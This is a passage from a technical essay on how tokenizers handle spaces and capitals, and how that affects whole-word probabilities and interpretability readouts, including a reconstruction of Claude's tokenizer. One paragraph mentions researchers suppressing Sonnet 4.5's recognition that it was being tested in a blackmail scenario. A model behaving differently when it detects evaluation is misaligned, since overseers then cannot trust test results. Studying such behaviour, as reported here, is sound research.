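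It is also unclear how to use a word frame to read a single state. A state that is about to produce " Hawaii" should promote " Hawai", but there is no reason to expect it to promote "i" until " Hawai" is in the text. Valois and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using concept frames to choose among possible continuations while the model writes, since each continuation already contains its tokens. For a fixed direction, a high score for "i" would be almost no evidence of a connection to Hawaii.

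### The probability of a whole word

For a prediction in context, one can calculate a word's probability from the model itself. The usual method multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(word | context) = p(t₁ | context) × p(t₂ | context, t₁) × …

In *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, Oh and Schuler (2024) show that the product of a word's token probabilities is not quite the probability of the word. GPT-2 splits " matron" into " mat" and "ron". The product for " matron" is the probability of " mat" times that of "ron", so it can never exceed the probability of " mat", even after "I was a", where "matron" is much more plausible than "mat". This happens because the probability of " mat" includes all the cases in which the word continues. If the model is certain of both " mat" and "ron", the words "mat" and "matron"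 each get a probability of 1, and the total is 2.

The cause is the leading-space convention, under which nothing marks the end of a word until the next token arrives. With the end-of-word symbol in the original version by Sennrich and colleagues, the last token would already show that the word was complete. Oh and Schuler correct the product by including the space after the word and removing the one before it:

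corrected P = product × P(space next | context, word) / P(space next | context)

Both space probabilities sum the probabilities of all tokens that begin with a space. In the invented figures below, the chance of a space after "I was a" is 98%.

| | "mat" | "matron" |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Chance that a space follows | 8% | 95% |
| Corrected probability | 0.16% | 1.74% |

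The correction reverses the order and makes "matron" about 11 times as probable as "mat". Pimentel and Meister (2024) independently proposed the same correction in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*. They assign each word a single sequence of tokens, although other sequences can spell it too. For instance, the model could write "table" as "ta" and "ble". An exact probability would add up the probabilities of all the sequences that spell the word.

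To compare models with human reading times, Oh and Schuler treat any text between two spaces as a word. For a label, it would be better to count punctuation as the end of a word too. Otherwise "river" followed by a comma would count as a different word, and a state near the end of a clause would appear to promote "river" less than it does.

When the probability of each spelling includes the end of the word, different spellings are separate outcomes, so the probabilities of "Hawaii" and "hawaii" can be added even though one has two tokens and the other four. This extends the sum over single-token spellings to split words without counting ambiguous fragments such as " ha". It doesn't settle whether "Hawaiian" belongs in the total, and words with many forms still have an advantage, as they do in any sum. It also takes more computation because the model must run again for each additional token,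 which is practical for a few chosen words but not for ranking a whole dictionary.

The calculation doesn't carry over to an intermediate state, which gives only the first factor. The second factor depends on a state at the next position, after the model has read the first piece. A fixed direction doesn't even give the first factor, because it has neither a preceding text nor a definite size. What one can measure is how much the direction changes a word's probability when one adds it to the model's states:

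word effect = average over prompts of [ln P(word | prompt, with the direction) − ln P(word | prompt)]

This is a word-level version of the labels that Gur-Arieh and colleagues get by amplifying a feature. It treats " Hawaii" and " river" alike, however many tokens each has. The result would depend on the strength of the intervention and on the prompts. If the direction might be specific to one spelling, the prompts should include both ordinary sentences and headings.

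## Vocabularies built so that one word has one entry

The readouts described so far take the vocabulary as given, but a developer can prevent many spelling variants by rewriting the text before building the vocabulary. Machine-translation researchers did this early on for capitals, and *UniCase* (2020) describes two of their methods. Inline casing lowercases the text and adds a tag before each word that had capitals. Case factors build each token's input vector from two parts, one for the lowercase string and one for its case, instead of adding tags. Land and Meister combine a form of inline casing with a new way of writing spaces.

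### Boundary markers and case codes

The method adds three symbols to the alphabet: a boundary marker, written here as ·, a code ⇧ for words with an initial capital, and a code ⇪ for words in all capitals.

1. Put a marker on both sides of every word. Mark punctuation and numbers only on a side that borders a space.
2. If a word has capitals, put ⇧ or ⇪ before its opening marker and lowercase the word.
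3. Delete every single space that lies between two markers.
4. Cut the text into chunks, with the markers and codes attached, and learn the vocabulary as usual.

Here is the earlier sentence about the hen, written both ways, with ␣ for a space and slashes between chunks:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The hen saw the cat (the grey one). |
| Marked | ⇧·the· ·hen· ·saw· ·the· ·cat· ·(·the· ·grey· ·one·). |
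| Spaces deleted | ⇧·the··hen··saw··the··cat··(·the··grey··one·). |
| Chunks with markers | ⇧·the· / ·hen· / ·saw· / ·the· / ·cat· / ·( / ·the· / ·grey· / ·one· / ). |
| Chunks with leading spaces | The / ␣hen / ␣saw / ␣the / ␣cat / ␣( / the / ␣grey / ␣one / ). |

To recover the original text, a program turns each pair of adjacent markers into a space, deletes the remaining markers and applies the case codes. Punctuation follows a different rule from words because if the comma in "the,cat" had a marker on both sides, the result would be "·the··,··cat·", which would decode to "the , cat".

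All three forms of "the" now contain the string "·the·". In the toy corpus from the first section, " the" appears six times, "The" three times and "the" twice. Under the leading-space convention, four merges produced three entries for the word. In the new notation, "·the·" occurs eleven times, three of them after ⇧, and four merges build it as the word's only whole entry. But a fifth merge would join ⇧ to "·the·" and create a second entry for the capitalized form. Land and Meister allow such merges because they keep the code and the word in one chunk.

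They also leave mixed-case words such as "JavaScript" unchanged, since neither code could restore the original. Inflection variants still have separate entries, with " river" and " rivers" becoming "·river·" and "·rivers·".

### Duplicates and compression

Land and Meister tested four versions of the method in the six languages whose duplicates they had counted, keeping the vocabulary at 34,685 entries. The table gives their results for byte-pair encoding. The last column is the average change in characters per token on new text across the six languages. A negative number means the same text takes more tokens.

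| What gets marked | English, differ by space | English, differ by case | Russian, differ by case | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (leading spaces) | 25.3% | 37.4% | 17.4% | 4.10 |
| Words | 0% | 36.4% | 22.5% | −9.3% |
| Words and punctuation | 0% | 36.2% | 22.4% | −2.2% |
| Words, punctuation and numbers | 0% | 35.8% | 22.1% | −0.5% |
| The same, with case codes | 0% | 33.6% | 20.8% | −0.3% |

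The vocabulary's design rules out spacing duplicates. Marking only words increases the number of tokens in a text, because a space next to a comma or a number is not between two markers and needs its own token. Marking punctuation and numbers as well eliminates nearly all of these extra tokens.

Case duplicates hardly fall. In English, the codes themselves account for only 2.2 points of the 3.8-percentage-point drop, and a third of vocabulary entries still differ from another entry only in capitalization. Frequent capitalized words get their own entries, as "The" did in the toy corpus. In Russian the share rises, presumably because some of the entries freed by removing spacing duplicates go to capitalized forms of other words. The remaining duplicates are likely to matter for top-token lists, since common words are the most likely to have both a lowercase and a capitalized entry.

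### Effects on prediction

To see whether models benefit, Land and Meister trained transformers with 298 million parameters in three languages, with three random seeds for each vocabulary. They measured bits per byte, where lower is better. These are the results for the byte-pair vocabularies:

| Language | Leading spaces | Words marked | Words, punctuation and numbers marked | The same, with case codes |
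|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.8853 | −0.0085 | −0.0053 | −0.0060 |
| Russian | 0.5503 | −0.0071 | −0.0068 | −0.0081 |
| Korean | 0.8543 | +0.0003 | +0.0003 | +0.0003 |

The English and Russian improvements are statistically significant but small, between 0.6% and 1.5%. The Korean differences are not significant. A second algorithm, MinGram, which aims to encode text in as few tokens as possible, produced the same pattern, except that the case codes helped English more (−0.0077 with them and −0.0032 without).

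When Schäfer and colleagues merged variants without marking the form, prediction got worse. Here the text keeps all spacing and case information, so the model can pool a word's occurrences without losing the form. The English model with only words marked did best among the byte-pair models, even though it was trained on about 9% less text for the same number of tokens.

The improvement may not come from removing duplicates. Land and Meister point out that their markers both merge the forms of whole words and mark where a word begins and ends. Korean had the largest share of spacing duplicates, so it should have gained the most if duplicates were the main problem. Perhaps many of the Korean pairs were never one word in two forms, because a short string can be a word after a space and a grammatical ending inside a longer word. Land and Meister leave the question open. They also tested only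 one model size, and their task benchmark results were too noisy to use.

### What markers would change in a top-token list

Nobody has yet compared top-token lists from models trained with and without these markers, so the benefits described here are inferred from the design. The markers would probably let a reader tell words from fragments. Under the leading-space convention, "he" without a space may be the pronoun after a bracket or a fragment from inside "breathed". With markers, the pronoun is "·he·" and the fragment is "he". The closing marker also shows that a word is complete, so the probability of "·mat·" would not need the correction that Oh and Schuler proposed for "mat" and "matron".

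But the markers create new near-duplicates. Land and Meister note that a string can have up to four entries, with a marker on the left, on the right, on both sides or on neither. A list might contain both "·river·" and "·river", the second of which begins words such as "riverbank". Merging these two would be riskier than merging " river" and "river", because only "·river·" is the whole word.

Markers would also simplify experiments that feed a model single words to find which ones activate a direction. In Land and Meister's word segmentation test on isolated English words, about 65% were single tokens with markers, against 8% under the leading-space convention, where most whole-word entries begin with a space. Under that older convention, a common word typed without a space before it can therefore split into several fragments.

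### Claude's tokenizer

Attempts to reconstruct the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude models inspired Land and Meister's boundary markers, although the two schemes differ. Land describes these attempts in a 2026 article, *On the biology of Claude's tokenizer*. A program from the same research, *ctok*, calculates how many tokens Claude would use for a text. In its reconstruction, Claude's text contains separate symbols for the beginning and end of a word, and two case codes, "shift" and "caps".

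The evidence is indirect, because Anthropic's service reports the number of tokens in a message but not where each one begins and ends. The count includes a fixed number of tokens that frame the message, and subtracting them gives the count for the text itself. For Opus 4.7, the message "the" counts as 12 tokens, 11 of them for the frame, so "the" with its two boundary symbols must be a single entry. For the models from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6, "hello, world" counts as 10 tokens, 7 of them for the frame. The remaining 3 fit a division into "hello", the comma and "world", with the space represented by the boundary symbols on either side of it.

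The reconstruction's token counts were exact for both vocabularies it covers on 272 documents not used to build it, 250 of them from a collection of programming tasks. But a correct count does not prove that the reconstruction divides the text in the right places. If a model uses two tokens for "River", they could be a case code and "river", or "R" and "iver". The count is the same, but a top-token list would look quite different. A consistent pattern over thousands of words makes one rewriting rule more plausible than another, but *ctok* presents its divisions as one possibility among those with the same count.

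Anthropic's publications give some support for the case codes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes, in the caption for an experiment that swaps "France" for other countries, that the researchers ignored "formatting tokens for capitalization". Land and Meister also cite tokenization examples that Anthropic has published.

The vocabulary depends on the model generation. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, wrote that Opus 4.7 appeared to be the first model with a changed tokenizer, and quoted Anthropic's announcement that the same text can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens. *ctok* has evidence for 48,813 entries in the earlier vocabulary and 15,283 in the later one. It also uses the later vocabulary for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. In that vocabulary, "hello" takes two tokens. If other common words are split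 too, a readout that scores single tokens will show more fragments for these models than for their predecessors. Schäfer and colleagues calculated duplicate rates for Claude 2.1, a still older model, so those rates may not apply to any of these models.

### Published readouts of Claude

The Jacobian-lens experiments used models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations, which have the earlier vocabulary. One published list suggests which variants remain. To suppress Sonnet 4.5's recognition of being tested, Anthropic's researchers selected 28 tokens that had appeared among the top 20 at some point in a blackmail scenario. The list includes the inflection pairs "scenario" and "scenarios" and "experiment" and "experiments", and fragments such as "fict", "hypoth" and "evalu". Only "mock" appears in two capitalizations, and no word appears twice in the same spelling.

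One would expect this if Claude's vocabulary stored most words once for all spellings. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers chose the tokens by hand, the scenario's text is mostly lowercase, and a printed list may leave out leading spaces.

If the vocabulary has case codes, a capitalized "Mock" needs an explanation. It could be a merged entry for the code and the word, like "⇧·the·". It could also come from program code, where names such as "MockServer" are common. Land and Meister's method leaves the capitals in such names, so "Mock" could have its own entry as the first part of one. Whether Claude's tokenizer does the same would affect the label, because "Mock" could then be a sign of programming rather than a capitalized form of the word.

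The possible difference in vocabularies also matters when researchers copy a readout from one model to another. If Claude has one entry for "fictional", a score for that entry covers the word in the middle of a sentence, after a bracket and at the start of a line. Getting the same score in Qwen would require adding up the scores of its separate entries for different spellings. Donnelly and colleagues found that the two-word readout from Claude worked poorly in Qwen. A mismatch in spellings could explain at most a small part of this, since the labels and prompts also differed.

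### Reading a state before a capitalized word

If a case code comes before the word, the top next-token prediction before a capitalized word would be the code. None of these sources tests this, but it follows from the order of the tokens. After both "The capital of China is" and "The capital of France is", a model would first predict ⇧, and the city (such as "·beijing·") would appear one position later. In effect, the code adds up the probability of every capitalized word, so it groups different words that share a form instead of grouping the forms of one word.

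The problem would be worst near the final layer. Earlier layers may promote a word before the model has settled on its form, as Llama 2 did with "flower". The Jacobian lens should be affected less than the logit lens, because its scores include later positions, where "·beijing·" is likely. To get the probability of the whole word, a researcher could multiply the two steps:

P(Beijing | context) = P(⇧ | context) × P(·beijing· | context, ⇧)

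Multiple-choice tests would need the same care. Land and Meister use ⇧ to mark a single capital letter, so the answers "A", "B", "C" and "D" would all begin with the same token unless the vocabulary had merged entries for them. A program that read only the next token after "Answer:" could not then tell which option the model preferred. Adding ⇧ to the prompt and reading the token after it would solve this.

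*InCa and InDia* (Semenov and Popel, 2025) proposes a form of inline casing that records each word's most frequent capitalization in a dictionary and marks a word only where the text departs from it. "Beijing" would normally need no mark, but "River" at the start of a sentence would. The paper's title includes interpretability as an aim, but the results in its abstract are about robustness, with the method doing best in several tests on noisy text. Land and Meister also mention Wilken and Matusov (2019), whose translation model predicts a lowercase string and its case as separate outputs.

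| Way of writing capitals | Form of "Beijing" after a space | What a next-token readout would show |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-space convention | " Beijing" | the capitalized word |
| Case code | ⇧, then "·beijing·" | the code |
| Case code merged with the word | "⇧·beijing·" | the capitalized word |
| Mark only for unusual capitalization | the word, unmarked | the word |
| Case as a separate output | the word and its case at one position | the word and, separately, its case |

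In theory, the separate output seems best for labeling, since a reader would get one list for words and another for case. The dictionary method would show names directly but would still put a mark before the first word of most sentences.

Case codes could make some fixed directions easier to label and others harder. A direction that promotes capitalized words might have ⇧ at the top of its list, which would be easier to recognize than many unrelated capitalized words. But a direction for the United States could have "·us·" at the top, because "US" would be written as ⇪ followed by the same entry as the pronoun. Lowercasing an ordinary list causes the same confusion, but a reader can resolve it by checking the original tokens and finding " US". With a shared entry, the reader could identify the country only from the texts that activate the direction or from the text the model writes when the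 direction is amplified.
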